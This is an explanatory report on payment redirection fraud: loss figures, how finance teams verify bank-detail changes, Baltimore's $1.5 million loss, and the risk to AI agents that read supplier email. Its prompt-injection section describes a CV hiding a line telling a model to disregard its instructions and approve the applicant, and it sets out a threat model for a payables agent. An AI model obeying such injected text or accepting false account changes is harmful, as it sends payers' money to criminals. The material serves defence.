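# Payment redirection fraud as a threat to AI agents that read email

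## What are payment redirection fraud and email-reading agents?

Payment redirection fraud is a deception that diverts a payment the victim meant to make into an account the criminal controls. Usually, a company owes a supplier for goods it has received, and a criminal posing as the supplier emails the company to announce a new bank account. The company then pays the correct amount into the criminal's account. The FBI counts most such cases as business email compromise (BEC), which is fraud by email from a hijacked or imitated business account, usually to obtain a money transfer. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put BEC losses for 2025 at $3 billion.

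For most of the fraud's history, fraudsters had to fool a person, usually an accounts payable clerk, who processes suppliers' bills. Companies have begun to hand parts of that clerk's work to email-reading agents, which are systems built on a language model that read messages and attachments and can act on them through software tools. Microsoft describes one in use at Farmlands Cooperative, a farmer-owned rural supplier in New Zealand. The agent reads incoming supplier emails, summarises the changes suppliers request so that staff can approve them, and drafts follow-ups on delayed orders. It automates half of the cooperative's email traffic about purchase orders. The outcome when a fraudster's email reaches such an agent depends on how companies pay their bills.

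### One invoice, from arrival to payment

Suppose a city government orders forty office chairs. Its purchasing department issues a purchase order, which records the items and the agreed price. The chairs arrive, somebody counts them and fills in a receiving document, and the furniture firm emails its invoice.

The next step is a three-way match, in which the clerk compares the quantities and prices on the purchase order, the receiving document and the invoice. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021), a manual for local governments, describes this as standard practice. If all three documents agree, somebody authorised the purchase and the goods arrived. Matching is slow, partly because the documents "almost never match", according to O'Reilly's *Accounts Payable Best Practices*. It is also impossible for bills that have no purchase order, such as the electricity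 bill, an example given in AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process*.

The clerk also links the invoice to the supplier record, the payer's stored entry for that supplier, which includes the account to pay. (Accountants call the full set of these records the vendor master file.) A manager whose spending limit covers the amount approves the invoice. The finance department groups approved invoices into a payment run, often weekly or monthly. Payment release is the final approval that sends a prepared payment to the bank. A supervisor should then compare the report of scheduled payments with the report of payments made, in case somebody altered a payment in between. The Washington guidance also divides the work, where an organisation has enough staff, so that the people who authorise payments do not record them, issue them or reconcile the bank account. One example in the guidance is a rule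 that clerks who process invoices may not add or edit suppliers.

Nearly all of this checks the purchase and the amount. The three-way match covers quantities and prices, and purchase orders and delivery notes are unlikely to include the supplier's account number. So if the number in the supplier record is wrong, the invoice for forty chairs still matches, the manager remembers approving the chairs, the two payment reports agree, and the money goes to the wrong account. To prevent this, the organisation has to rely on its controls over the supplier record. The Washington State Auditor's Office asks for controls on any change to a supplier's contact or banking information, and it advises clerks to contact the requester through details already on file before acting on a request.

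### Where the false account number enters

A bank-detail change request is a message asking a payer to replace the account number held for a supplier. Some of these requests are legitimate, because suppliers do change banks. The Australian bank ANZ describes a fraudulent one, in which an employee receives an email that appears to come from a familiar supplier, includes a recent invoice and asks for an update to the supplier's bank details. The employee makes the change and pays, then learns of the fraud when the real supplier calls about a missed payment.

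The change takes effect in the supplier record, so every later step uses the false number. Nobody inside the paying company sees an error. The supplier is the first to have a reason to complain, but a supplier who gives customers thirty days to pay may not complain for some time, and losses can pile up meanwhile. IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, which covers complaints up to the end of 2016, reports that some perpetrators changed the remittance location, the place where payments go, and so redirected all the invoice payments that followed.

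### The forms of business email compromise

Some common labels for BEC describe how the criminal makes the message believable and others describe whom the criminal impersonates, so a single email can fit two labels. For this report, the useful distinction is whether the payer really owes the money.

Some criminals break into a supplier's real email account, often by tricking someone there out of a password. They can then read past correspondence, see who owes what, and send customers a genuine invoice with altered bank details from the supplier's usual address. IC3 describes a related case in which criminals hack an employee's personal email account and send requests for invoice payments to the business contacts they find there. The employer may not find out until one of those contacts gets in touch about an invoice. IC3 also records the name "Supplier Swindle" for the general pattern, in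 which a business with a longstanding supplier is asked to pay an invoice into a different account. These requests have also come by fax and telephone.

A criminal using a lookalike address imitates the supplier's address without using the supplier's email account. The criminal registers a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) that differs from the real one by a character or an extra word. The message may concern a real debt or a made-up one, so a lookalike address alone is not enough to tell whether the case is payment redirection.

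Fraudsters who impersonate executives mostly ask for money that nobody owes. Microsoft (2026) analysed a campaign of more than a million emails, sent between 3 and 5 August 2026, whose senders posed as the chief executives of the recipients' own companies. The emails told accounts payable departments to pay nearly $50,000 for an annual subscription to ServiceNow, a maker of business software. They included a fabricated invoice below the supposed executive's signature, followed by an invented exchange between the executive and ServiceNow's president, whose address used a lookalike domain registered on 31 July. Microsoft found signs that the senders had used generative AI to build their templates, but could not establish how much of the content AI had produced. The three-way match has a fair chance of catching an invented debt like this one, since the company has no purchase order and received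 nothing. A company that buys software subscriptions without purchase orders would lose that protection.

Payroll diversion redirects wages. IC3's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* describes emails to human resources or payroll staff that appear to come from employees and ask to change their direct-deposit accounts. The new account is generally linked to a prepaid card. This is also payment redirection because the employer owes the wages, but the payee is an employee instead of a supplier, and there is no invoice to match.

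### Why email authentication does not help against a hijacked mailbox

Mail systems check senders using three standards. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) attaches a cryptographic signature that the receiving system can verify. Neither requires the domain it checks to match the "From" address that the recipient sees. The third standard, DMARC, passes a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches or is related to the one in the "From" address. It also lets the domain's owner publish a preference for what receivers should do with messages that fail.

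This works against a criminal who forges the supplier's exact domain from outside, if the supplier has published a strict policy and the receiving system honours it. Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain for that message. The standard's exclusions include visually similar domains, misleading display names, the content of the message, and the authentication of anything other than a domain, such as the person who sent the message.

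When criminals control the supplier's real mailbox, their email leaves through the supplier's own servers, with a valid signature and the correct domain. It passes DMARC, which cannot distinguish the supplier's bookkeeper from an intruder logged in as the bookkeeper. In ITPro's *Email spoofing attacks are still a major threat for FTSE 100 companies*, an interviewee named Basset says of compromised accounts that "everything checks out at the email authentication level". Email from a lookalike domain can also pass, because the criminal owns the domain and can authorise mail from it.

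Replying to the email to ask whether the change is genuine doesn't help either, because the intruder can answer. The clerk has to confirm the change out-of-band, through a different channel from the one that carried the request, so that control of the email account doesn't also give the intruder control of the confirmation. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends secondary channels for any change in account information. The usual method is callback verification, which means phoning the supplier on a number obtained before the request and independently of it. An AI agent needs the same check, because a DMARC pass doesn't prove that the supplier wrote the email.

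### The parts of an email-reading agent

An email-reading agent has five parts relevant to payment redirection fraud. The *model* is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The *instructions* are text from the operator or user that describes the job. The *material read* is everything else that reaches the model, such as emails, attachments and company records. The *tools* are software functions the agent can call, for instance to open a supplier record or draft an invoice. The *permissions* limit what those tools may do.

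Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a commercial example, an agent inside Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software for companies. The agent watches a designated mailbox and picks up emails with PDF attachments. Text-recognition software then extracts the invoice data. The agent has general natural-language instructions for handling supplier invoices, and it uses the accounting software much as an employee would, opening pages, choosing actions and typing in data. The AI decides each of these steps from the context rather than following a fixed script.

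The agent first looks for the supplier by exact matches on official identifiers such as tax registration numbers, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*. It also compares names and addresses, and when exact matching fails, it can run an AI search over the supplier list and past transactions. If it finds no match, a human supervisor can tell it to create a supplier record from the details on the invoice. The software blocks that record until a person unblocks it. Microsoft explains that this is because the agent has no function for approving suppliers, and companies usually approve suppliers and their bank accounts by talking to the supplier and having a person call its finance department.

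Its permissions are narrow in other ways. An administrator decides what the agent can see and change. It has its own user identity, so the records attribute its actions to it and not to an employee. It prepares drafts and cannot post an invoice to the accounts without human approval. However, Microsoft says the agent does not support purchase order matching, approval flows or anomaly detection, so the three-way match for the forty chairs would have to happen elsewhere. Microsoft also recommends keeping the monitored mailbox internal and having employees forward invoices to it, so that a person sees each invoice first and has a chance to spot fraud. Other companies may give their agents more or less authority, and the risk changes accordingly.

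### Prompt injection and false claims

An outsider can mislead such an agent in two different ways. One is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction from its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a short article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, uses the example of a recruiter whose software asks a language model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has followed a command in text that the recruiter supplied as data. Security specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection because the applicant had no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote something the system would later read.

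The weakness exists because language models do not separate instructions from data. Both arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command to the database behind it. Programmers can prevent that with queries that keep commands and data apart. For language models, developers can train the model to prioritize its instructions, or mark outside text as data. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder but doubts that any of them will eliminate the weakness. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

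A false claim is an untrue statement that misleads an agent without giving it any hidden instruction. Suppose another applicant's CV lists a degree that the applicant never earned. The model follows only the recruiter's instructions, applies the criteria correctly and gives the CV a high score. The error came from the CV, and the model could have caught it only by checking with the university or noticing an inconsistency in the CV.

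The two CVs call for different defences. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop the hidden line in the first CV but not the invented degree in the second. Checking the degree with the university would expose the lie, but it would not stop a model that had already followed instructions on the page.

Ordinary payment redirection fraud relies on a false claim that a supplier has a new bank account. The email also asks the payer to update the account details, but this request alone is not prompt injection. It is made openly in the supplier's name, suppliers are entitled to make such requests, and the payer has its own rules for handling them. An agent that updates the record may therefore be following its operator's instructions exactly. The fraud becomes prompt injection when the email or attached invoice contains instructions that only the operator should give, such as telling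 the agent to skip a check that the operator requires. A fraudster can put both the false claim and the injected instructions in the same message.

### A threat model for this fraud

A threat model is a written description of what security engineers are defending against. It identifies what is worth protecting (the asset), what the attacker can reach and wants to achieve, which parts of the system the defender assumes are outside the attacker's control, and what harm a successful attack would cause. David C similarly advises anyone building on a language model to understand how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker's goals might be, and what normal operation looks like. The threat model for payment redirection against an email-reading agent is roughly as follows.

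| Element | In this fraud |
|---|---|
| Asset | Money the payer owes a real supplier, and the account number in the supplier record that decides where it goes |
| Attacker's access | Can send emails and attachments that the agent reads. In the harder case, also controls the supplier's real mailbox. Cannot log in to the payer's accounting software or bank |
| Attacker's aim | To have a payment the payer intends to make arrive in an account the attacker controls |
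| Trusted parts | The operator's instructions, the accounting software, the supplier's details as they stood before the request, and the staff who approve and release payments |
| Harm | The payer's money goes to the criminal, the supplier remains unpaid, and later payments may follow the same route |

"Trusted" here means only that the attacker does not control the part. For example, the manager who approves an invoice is honest but can still be wrong. The table leaves out some real crimes. A dishonest employee could edit the supplier record, or an intruder inside the payer's email system could pose as a colleague by writing from that colleague's real account.

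The table does not list the language model among the trusted parts, even though the attacker has not tampered with it. The attacker writes some of what the model reads, and if David C is right that a model cannot reliably keep such text apart from its instructions, a payment it prepares after reading a stranger's email may reflect the stranger's wishes. The payer therefore has to check what the agent produces against something the attacker could not have written.

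## How much money does this fraud take, and what do the figures count?

The most widely quoted loss figures come from complaints that victims file with IC3. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* ranks BEC second among all crime types by money lost, behind investment fraud, which accounted for $8.6 billion. The first two columns of figures below are the FBI's, and the last two are calculated from its totals.

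| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Mean loss per complaint | Share of all losses reported to IC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | about $137,000 | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | about $129,000 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | about $123,000 | 15% |

BEC losses fell in 2024 and rose 10% in 2025, ending 3% above their 2023 level. Losses from all crimes reported to IC3 grew by about two thirds over the same two years, and investment fraud accounted for roughly half of that growth. BEC's share of total losses therefore shrank, but in 2025 it still accounted for 15% of losses and only 2.5% of complaints.

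### Why the mean misleads

The last mean in the table, about $123,000, may be far more than a typical victim loses, because a few very large thefts can raise a mean well above most losses. The City of Portland, Oregon, lost $6.7 million to one fraud in 2025, about as much as 55 complaints at that mean. The effect is easiest to see in a small group. Complainants under 20 filed 73 BEC complaints in 2025, with losses of $15.1 million. Their mean loss of about $207,000 was well above the mean for complainants in their forties or fifties. A few large losses probably explain the figure, since people under 20 are unlikely to be the richest targets for invoice fraud.

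A median loss would be more informative than a mean, but the FBI's totals and counts aren't enough to calculate one. The two can be far apart. In *Targeting scams* (2026), Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, a government body, counts about 28,200 reports to its Scamwatch service in 2025 that involved a financial loss. The mean loss was nearly A$11,900 and the median was A$400. Those reports cover every kind of scam, including many small online shopping frauds, so the gap may be narrower for BEC alone.

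The mean can also understate how much a successful fraud takes. The FBI's average of $20,699 for all crimes is total losses divided by total complaints, including those with no loss. The BEC means above have the same flaw, because a company that reports a failed attempt adds a complaint but no loss. The decline since 2023 may therefore reflect more reports of small or failed frauds, and is weak evidence that successful frauds are taking less money.

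### What the FBI counts as BEC

The FBI defines business email compromise (BEC) as a scam on businesses or individuals who work with suppliers or regularly pay by wire transfer. The fraudsters compromise email accounts, or other channels such as phone numbers and virtual meeting applications, to obtain an unauthorised transfer. This definition covers diverted supplier payments, invented invoices from fake chief executives, redirected wages and fraud in house purchases. In one case from August 2025, people closing on a home wired more than $449,000 after someone impersonating their attorneys emailed them.

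IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, and it has no separate type for a changed supplier account. The $3 billion therefore includes an unknown amount that is not payment redirection as this report uses the term.

Actual losses to payment redirection could also be higher than the total. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report. The FBI warns that its ransomware figures leave out incidents that organisations report directly to its field offices, and the same gap probably affects BEC. Some redirected payments may be counted under other crime types, such as phishing and spoofing, which had 191,561 complaints in 2025.

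The dollar amounts are "adjusted losses". IC3's analysts review complaints as appropriate, assign the crime type and adjusted loss, and convert foreign currencies and remove duplicate losses where possible. They may revise a figure as an investigation proceeds. The FBI does not explain in its data notes whether an adjusted loss falls when a victim gets money back, so subtracting recoveries from the $3 billion may not give the net loss.

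### A British series for redirected invoices

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring this fraud alone. UK Finance, a trade body, collects the figures from banks and other payment firms. Its "invoice and mandate scam" category corresponds to payment redirection fraud and includes both consumers and businesses as victims. Fraud in which criminals impersonate chief executives is a separate category.

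British victims lost £41.3 million to invoice and mandate scams in 2025, in 2,305 cases, and £5.6 million to CEO fraud, in 197 cases. If American BEC had a similar mix, most of the FBI's total would be payment redirection, but I know of no figures that establish this. The British categories also overlap somewhat because, as UK Finance notes, a fake chief executive commonly asks for a change to payment details.

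British losses to these scams fell by 40% from £68.8 million in 2020, and both losses and cases in 2025 were the lowest since the series began. Business accounts lost £28.0 million of the 2025 total, a mean of about £23,000 per case. Each case is one account, not one victim. Victims got back 48% of the money overall, through refunds from their own banks or recovery from the receiving account. Businesses got back 38%, compared with 71% for individuals. UK Finance's loss totals include the money that was returned.

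Australian losses to payment redirection, by contrast, rose 9% in 2025 to A$166.8 million, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. However, the Centre treats "payment redirection" and "business email compromise" as two names for one scam, so its figures may include payments for invented debts. The comparison with the previous year is also uncertain, because the bank-founded exchange that supplies part of the data stopped disclosing which banks contribute.

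### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI tags complaints that mention artificial intelligence. In 2025 the tag covered 135 BEC complaints with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of all BEC losses. Across all crime types, it covered 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams.

These figures concern criminals who use AI. The FBI describes chat generators that quickly produce official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, and cloned voices used to request wire transfers. It gives no count of AI agents that criminals have deceived, and the tag can't be used to count them, because a complaint only has to mention AI to receive it. If a company's own payables agent accepted a false account number and the company mentioned the agent in its complaint, that complaint would presumably receive the same tag as one about a cloned voice.

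The 1% figure is also a poor measure of how often criminals use AI, because a clerk who receives a fluent email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The FBI makes a related point about investment scams. It says the gap between the losses tagged as involving AI and the total of more than $8 billion shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show that, because scams that used no AI would also produce one. Still, for written messages, an undercount of AI use seems much more likely than an overcount.

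British police figures have the same weakness. In 2025–26, the City of London Police received 956 reports in which victims identified AI, up from 193 the year before, and the associated losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. These reports cover all types of fraud, and investment fraud is the largest group. Part of the rise may also come from victims who have learned to look for AI.

Individual losses can be very large. *Fraud Assessment 2025*, by the British government's National Assessment Centre, describes a finance worker who transferred £20 million in February 2024 after a virtual meeting with deepfake recreations of company employees. It also reports that organised criminals have used deepfake video and voice cloning in tailored payment frauds against large businesses.

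Investigators struggle to measure AI's part even when they have the emails. In the fake ServiceNow campaign of August 2026, Microsoft found long explanatory comments, labelled sections and highly uniform templates in the emails' underlying code, all of which are common in AI-generated code. The senders used accounts at several outside email services and directed 87.7% of the messages to users in the United States. They put each target's company and executive names on the invoice, and the receiving banks varied between samples. But the supposedly forwarded messages lacked the headers of real ones, and the emails gave contradictory accounts of who had sent the invoice.

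Microsoft did not report how many recipients paid. At nearly $50,000 each, around 600 payments, or fewer than one for every 1,600 emails, would have matched all the AI-tagged BEC losses of 2025. Possibly no one paid. Email counts measure attempts, which automation makes easy to make in large numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, another automated BEC campaign reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026). Yet BEC activity over that quarter largely returned to its historical norm after a brief surge in April.

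### Freezing the money before it moves

Wire transfers and payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network for transfers between bank accounts, appear to make up 86% of the transactions in the FBI's chart for BEC. Victims have some chance of recovering this money because it first lands in a bank account, where the bank can freeze it if the criminal hasn't yet moved it.

IC3 has had a Recovery Asset Team since 2018 to help victims recover stolen transfers. The team's procedure is called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The victim asks the sending bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint with the full transaction details. The team then asks the receiving bank to freeze the funds. If the money has already gone to a second account, the team can request a freeze there too. For transfers abroad, it works with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a US Treasury bureau,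 and with foreign police.

In 2025 the team began 3,900 such actions, covering $1.164 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million of it. The FBI calls this a 58% success rate, but it covers only the money in cases the team took up, which include all types of fraud. BEC used to make up most of those cases, but technical support scams and bank account takeovers grew in 2025. Even if all the frozen money had come from BEC, it would equal only 22% of the BEC losses reported that year. Victims may also have to wait for the banks or a court to release the frozen money.

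*United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2025) describes a case in Portland. In February 2025, a scammer allegedly posed as an employee of a city contractor, got into a payment system and replaced the contractor's bank details, so a payment meant for the contractor went to an account the scammer chose. These allegations come from a civil forfeiture complaint. If they are right, the fraud was payment redirection in the strict sense, but the scammer changed the account number directly and did not need a clerk to enter it.

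The receiving account was already linked to another fraud. In March 2025, an elderly home buyer in Missouri had received a fraudulent email in the name of a title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to the same account. The Recovery Asset Team got the account frozen. Its owner turned out to be the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. When the FBI's Portland office reported the city's loss in April, the team found the account in its records and alerted the receiving bank, which contacted the city's bank.

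The two official accounts differ on what happened next. The FBI says the city's bank issued a recall of the wire. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon says the FBI seized $6,748,680 from the account under a warrant on 16 April. Both could be true if the recall had not returned the money by then. In either version, the money was still in the account weeks after the diversion, probably because the account had been frozen earlier.

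Recovery was slower for a workers' union in Dorchester, Massachusetts, which lost $6.4 million in January 2023 after an email that appeared to come from its investment manager. The Department of Justice filed for forfeiture in June 2024 and eventually secured about $5.3 million, including property involved in laundering the proceeds.

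## How do finance departments verify a change of bank details?

Callback verification is the usual defence against false requests to change bank details. Payment bodies, public auditors and health services in the United States, Britain and Australia recommend some form of it. A clerk who follows the advice loosely can still end up talking to the criminal.

### The call, step by step

Suppose the furniture firm that sold the city its forty chairs emails to say it has changed banks. The steps below combine advice from several organisations.

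1. The clerk leaves the supplier record alone until the check is complete. WA Country Health Service's *Changing Creditor Payment Details Policy* (2025), which covers public health services in regional Western Australia, requires a call before anyone submits the change. Once a false number is in the record, the next payment run will use it. Waiting costs an honest supplier a late payment at worst.

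2. The clerk finds a phone number that did not come with the request. In Nacha's *Business Email Compromise, Vendor Impersonation Fraud, and Payments* (2019), the body that writes the rules for the ACH network tells payers to use a number they already know. A criminal can put any number in an email and answer it.

3. The clerk asks for someone the city already deals with. NHS National Services Scotland's *Bank Mandate Fraud* recommends "a known, named contact". A person who handles the firm's banking will know whether it has moved, whereas whoever picks up the phone might confirm the change just to be helpful.

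4. The contact, not the clerk, reads out the new account number. If the clerk reads it out, a busy contact may agree without checking. NHS National Services Scotland also advises asking for the current account details. NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Payment diversion fraud* (2026), guidance for the health service in England, suggests asking for the amounts and dates of the last three transactions. Those questions could expose a stranger, but an intruder who has read the firm's mailbox may well know the answers.

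5. The clerk writes down what happened, including the number dialled, where it came from, who answered and what they said. At WA Country Health Service, team leaders review each check and decide whether the supplier gave suitable verbal confirmation. They can't do that from a ticked box.

6. A second person approves the change. NHS National Services Scotland wants line managers to examine both the paperwork and the steps taken to verify it. This can catch a call that the clerk skipped or made to the wrong number, and it makes it harder for a dishonest employee to redirect payments alone.

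7. The city holds the first payment to the new account for a short time, which gives the real supplier a chance to object. Bennett (2025), in *Tips for Originators to Comply with the 2026 Risk Management Rules*, advises payers to run regular reports of payments to new accounts and confirm that each was intentional.

At WA Country Health Service, the accounts payable team must call the supplier to confirm a change of bank details, even when hospital staff say they have already called. The policy gives no reason, but one may be that the team can't be sure which number the hospital staff used.

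### What makes a channel independent

The FBI advises using a secondary channel to verify a change of bank details, but leaves the payer to work out which channels are independent. A channel is independent if the criminal did not supply its contact details and cannot answer calls or messages sent through it. Some channels that look separate do not meet both conditions.

Calling a phone number given in the request does not verify the change, because a fraudster would have supplied that number. The Association for Financial Professionals, a US body for corporate treasury staff, published one survey respondent's account of this mistake (AFP, 2026). Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts payable team confirmed them by calling the number in the email. The company lost nothing, but only by luck. Its system failed to update the details properly, so the first payment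 went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, which was returned because the fraudulent account could not accept wires.

A phone number in the payer's own records can also be false. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority warns that a fraudster may first ask to change the contact details, to prepare for changing the account, and tells staff to check that the details on file have not changed recently. The New Mexico Office of the State Auditor's *Risk Advisory Electronic Vendor Fraud* (2020) similarly advises suspicion when there are several requests about one account or when a request changes more than one of the account's details.

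Official advice differs on where to find the supplier's phone number. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters* (2023) recommends contact information that is "known, reliable and already on file". WA Country Health Service prefers an outside source, such as a telephone directory or official website, or an invoice it has already paid, and allows the supplier record only as a last resort. This order better protects against a supplier record that someone has altered. But NHS National Services Scotland warns that fraudsters can also change entries at Companies House, the British company register. Comparing two sources, as the NHS Counter Fraud Authority suggests, seems safer than trusting either alone. If the number on file differs from the one on the supplier's website, the clerk has a reason to investigate before calling.

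Replying in the same email thread is not an independent check when the criminal controls the mailbox. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Cybersecurity frauds are targeting direct deposit payroll at local governments* describes fraudsters who intercepted verification emails to employees and answered them. Nacha advises forwarding the message to an address typed in by hand or picked from a known address book. This defeats a lookalike address because the email goes to the real supplier, but an intruder in the supplier's mailbox would still receive it. In Bennett's example, a supplier asks for the change by phone, and the payer may confirm it by phone or email using contact details in its own database. Email is a different channel in that case, but a criminal who made the phone call may also have the supplier's email password.

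WA Country Health Service allows one exception to its phone rule. If a contracted doctor cannot be reached by phone because of overseas travel, staff may confirm the change by email, but only at the doctor's official WA Health address. This prevents a criminal from confirming the change from an invented address, but it would not help if the criminal had broken into the official account.

An incoming call proves little, whatever number it shows, because the caller chose to make it. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority tells staff to note a suspicious caller's number and ring back on the details they already hold. NHS National Services Scotland's simpler advice to call back through the supplier's switchboard is better, because a good impostor will not sound suspicious. A clerk who leaves a voicemail should ring again later, because a returned call is also an incoming call.

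Cloned voices make incoming calls more convincing. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority says criminals increasingly use AI to imitate chief executives and finance directors. In AFP's survey, 7% of organisations that had experienced attempted or actual payment fraud reported a deepfake attempt. A cloned voice does not let a criminal answer the furniture firm's switchboard, so a callback still works if the clerk relies on the number dialled, not on how familiar the speaker sounds. The callback fails if the criminal has also taken over the supplier's phone, which may be more of a risk with mobiles. In AFP's figures on mobile phone fraud, 36% of organisations had received fraudulent texts from a known number on a compromised device.

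### How Baltimore paid $1.5 million to the wrong account

The City of Baltimore keeps its suppliers' accounts in Workday, an online system. On 9 December 2024, a fraudster submitted a form to gain access to the account of a regular city contractor. The form used a real employee's name but a non-company email address. The contractor's president later told investigators that this employee had no role in the company's finances. Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025) draws these details from the report by the city's inspector general, Isabel Mercedes Cumming.

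An accounts payable employee approved the form two days later, and the fraudster gained access to the contractor's Workday account. The employee told investigators that the department's protocol did not include contacting the supplier or verifying email addresses.

That same day the fraudster began trying to change the contractor's bank account. American businesses often accept a voided cheque as evidence of an account number, and the fraudster's submissions included a fake one. According to Reutter (2025), in *Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook*, the first employee accepted it, which created a new bank account entry for the contractor. The fraudster sent another change request on 7 January, and two more employees approved it. Neither could later recall seeing the voided cheque. News reports differ on whether those approvals came in January or February, but agree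 that the new account became active on 19 February.

The city paid $803,384.44 into the fraudster's account on 21 February and $721,236.60 on 10 March. On 13 March the fraudster's bank alerted the city's bank. City officials told The Baltimore Banner that the receiving bank had flagged the payment because the account holder's name did not match the intended company. The city recovered the second payment but not the first. It then had to pay the contractor both amounts again, and it filed an insurance claim for the first payment.

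Accounts payable staff contacted the real contractor only after the bank's warning. The contractor did not know that its account information had changed, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*. Contacting the contractor in January would probably have prevented both payments.

The city's accounts payable department had no rule about phoning suppliers to verify new contacts or bank changes, and it kept no lists of the people authorised to sign for each supplier. A deputy comptroller said that the employees had broken no city policies and that the fraudster had submitted all the proper documents. Cumming's investigators found that Starlink, a satellite internet service, had no effect on the fraudster's access, although the comptroller's office had at first suggested that the fraudster used it to get around the city's location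 restrictions.

Baltimore had already lost $62,377 and $376,213 to two earlier frauds of this kind, and the inspector general had investigated both. The comptroller's office told her that the city may have changed its previous accounting system in response, but that nobody carried any such changes over to Workday. The accounts payable director acknowledged that the department had not fully adopted the recommended controls before it moved to the comptroller's office in January 2023.

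The city now requires a phone call for every bank change and waits 48 hours before the change takes effect. It has also introduced automated email alerts to supplier contacts, a restricted role for updating supplier profiles, and daily monitoring.

The phone call is the most important of these. In this case, two days already passed between the account change and the first payment, so a 48-hour wait would have helped only if someone had used it to ask the contractor. The alerts might have gone to the fraudster, who by then could access the contractor's account with their own address, although an alert that also went to an older contact could have exposed the fraud. The phone call also depends on which number the clerk uses. If the fraudster's form included a phone number, calling the newest contact in Workday would have reached the fraudster.

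### What the other checks miss

Dual approval requires two people to authorise a change or a payment. Bennett argues that a fraudster who tricks one person will struggle to trick two. This is plausible if the second person checks something the first did not. In Baltimore, three employees approved parts of the fraud, and the last two apparently did not look closely at the cheque, though it might have convinced them even if they had.

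Dual approval only helps if staff carry it out. Western Australia's Office of the Auditor General tested supplier records at public bodies in 2018–19 and found that the City of Gosnells had made 44 of 52 additions and amendments without an independent review. At the City of Busselton, employees who could change supplier records could also authorise payments to those suppliers. The cities of Belmont and Perth only spot-checked changes, although those checks did cover bank details.

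If a supplier's record already contains false bank details, a second approval of the payment won't catch them, because the payment matches the record. Erie County, New York, has one employee initiate an ACH payment and another, in a different unit, release it. After a fraud in 2021, the county added a requirement to phone suppliers about their bank details. Staff began using the new procedures in 2022, but the county did not formally adopt the written policy until 2024 (Erie County, 2024).

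With a supplier portal, suppliers log in to change their bank details instead of sending an email. New Mexico's auditor recommends confirming changes through a secure portal, fax or post, as well as by phone. A portal stops a criminal who can only send email, but the payer has to trust whoever controls the login. In Baltimore, a city employee approved the fraudster's access. Bennett recommends a second login factor, preferably a physical token or biometric, because fraudsters have tools to intercept codes sent by text or email. A second factor protects an existing supplier's login from theft, but it doesn't help if the payer enrols the wrong person.

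A test payment shows that an account exists and can receive money. EPCOR (2025), a US payments association, suggests two kinds for first-time payments. A prenote is an ACH message that carries no money, and micro-entries are deposits of less than a dollar whose amounts the recipient reports back. A criminal's account will usually pass because it is real and the criminal can read the amounts on the statement. Micro-entries would be informative if the clerk phoned the supplier on a known number and asked which amounts had arrived.

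An account-name check compares the payee name that the payer enters with the name on the receiving account before any money moves. In Britain the check is called Confirmation of Payee, and the NHS Counter Fraud Authority tells health service staff to use it on proposed new bank details. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the EU's version, Verification of Payee, since October 2025 under the Instant Payments Regulation. Business customers who submit payments in batches may opt out. A payment run is a batch, so a company that opts out could lose the check for most of its supplier payments.

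American payers can buy similar services, but these vary. According to Bennett, the most basic ones only confirm that an account with that number is open at the receiving bank, and the criminal's account would pass that check. Fuller services return the owner's name and address. One of these would probably have flagged Baltimore's new account before the first payment, because the name mismatch eventually alerted the receiving bank. The city has since discussed adding such tools.

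A match between the account name and the supplier's name does not show that the supplier asked for the change, because criminals may have an account under a similar business name. Honest suppliers also cause mismatches, for instance by trading under one name and banking under another, and staff who see many harmless mismatch warnings may start to ignore them. Finance staff therefore have good reason to stop and call the supplier whether or not the names match.

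### How often firms make the call

In AFP's January 2026 survey, 94% of respondents said their organisations verified transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. Respondents rated this the best of the survey's eight measures against BEC, with 63% calling it very effective and 31% effective. The bank Truist underwrote the survey, though AFP says its research department was solely responsible for the questions and conclusions.

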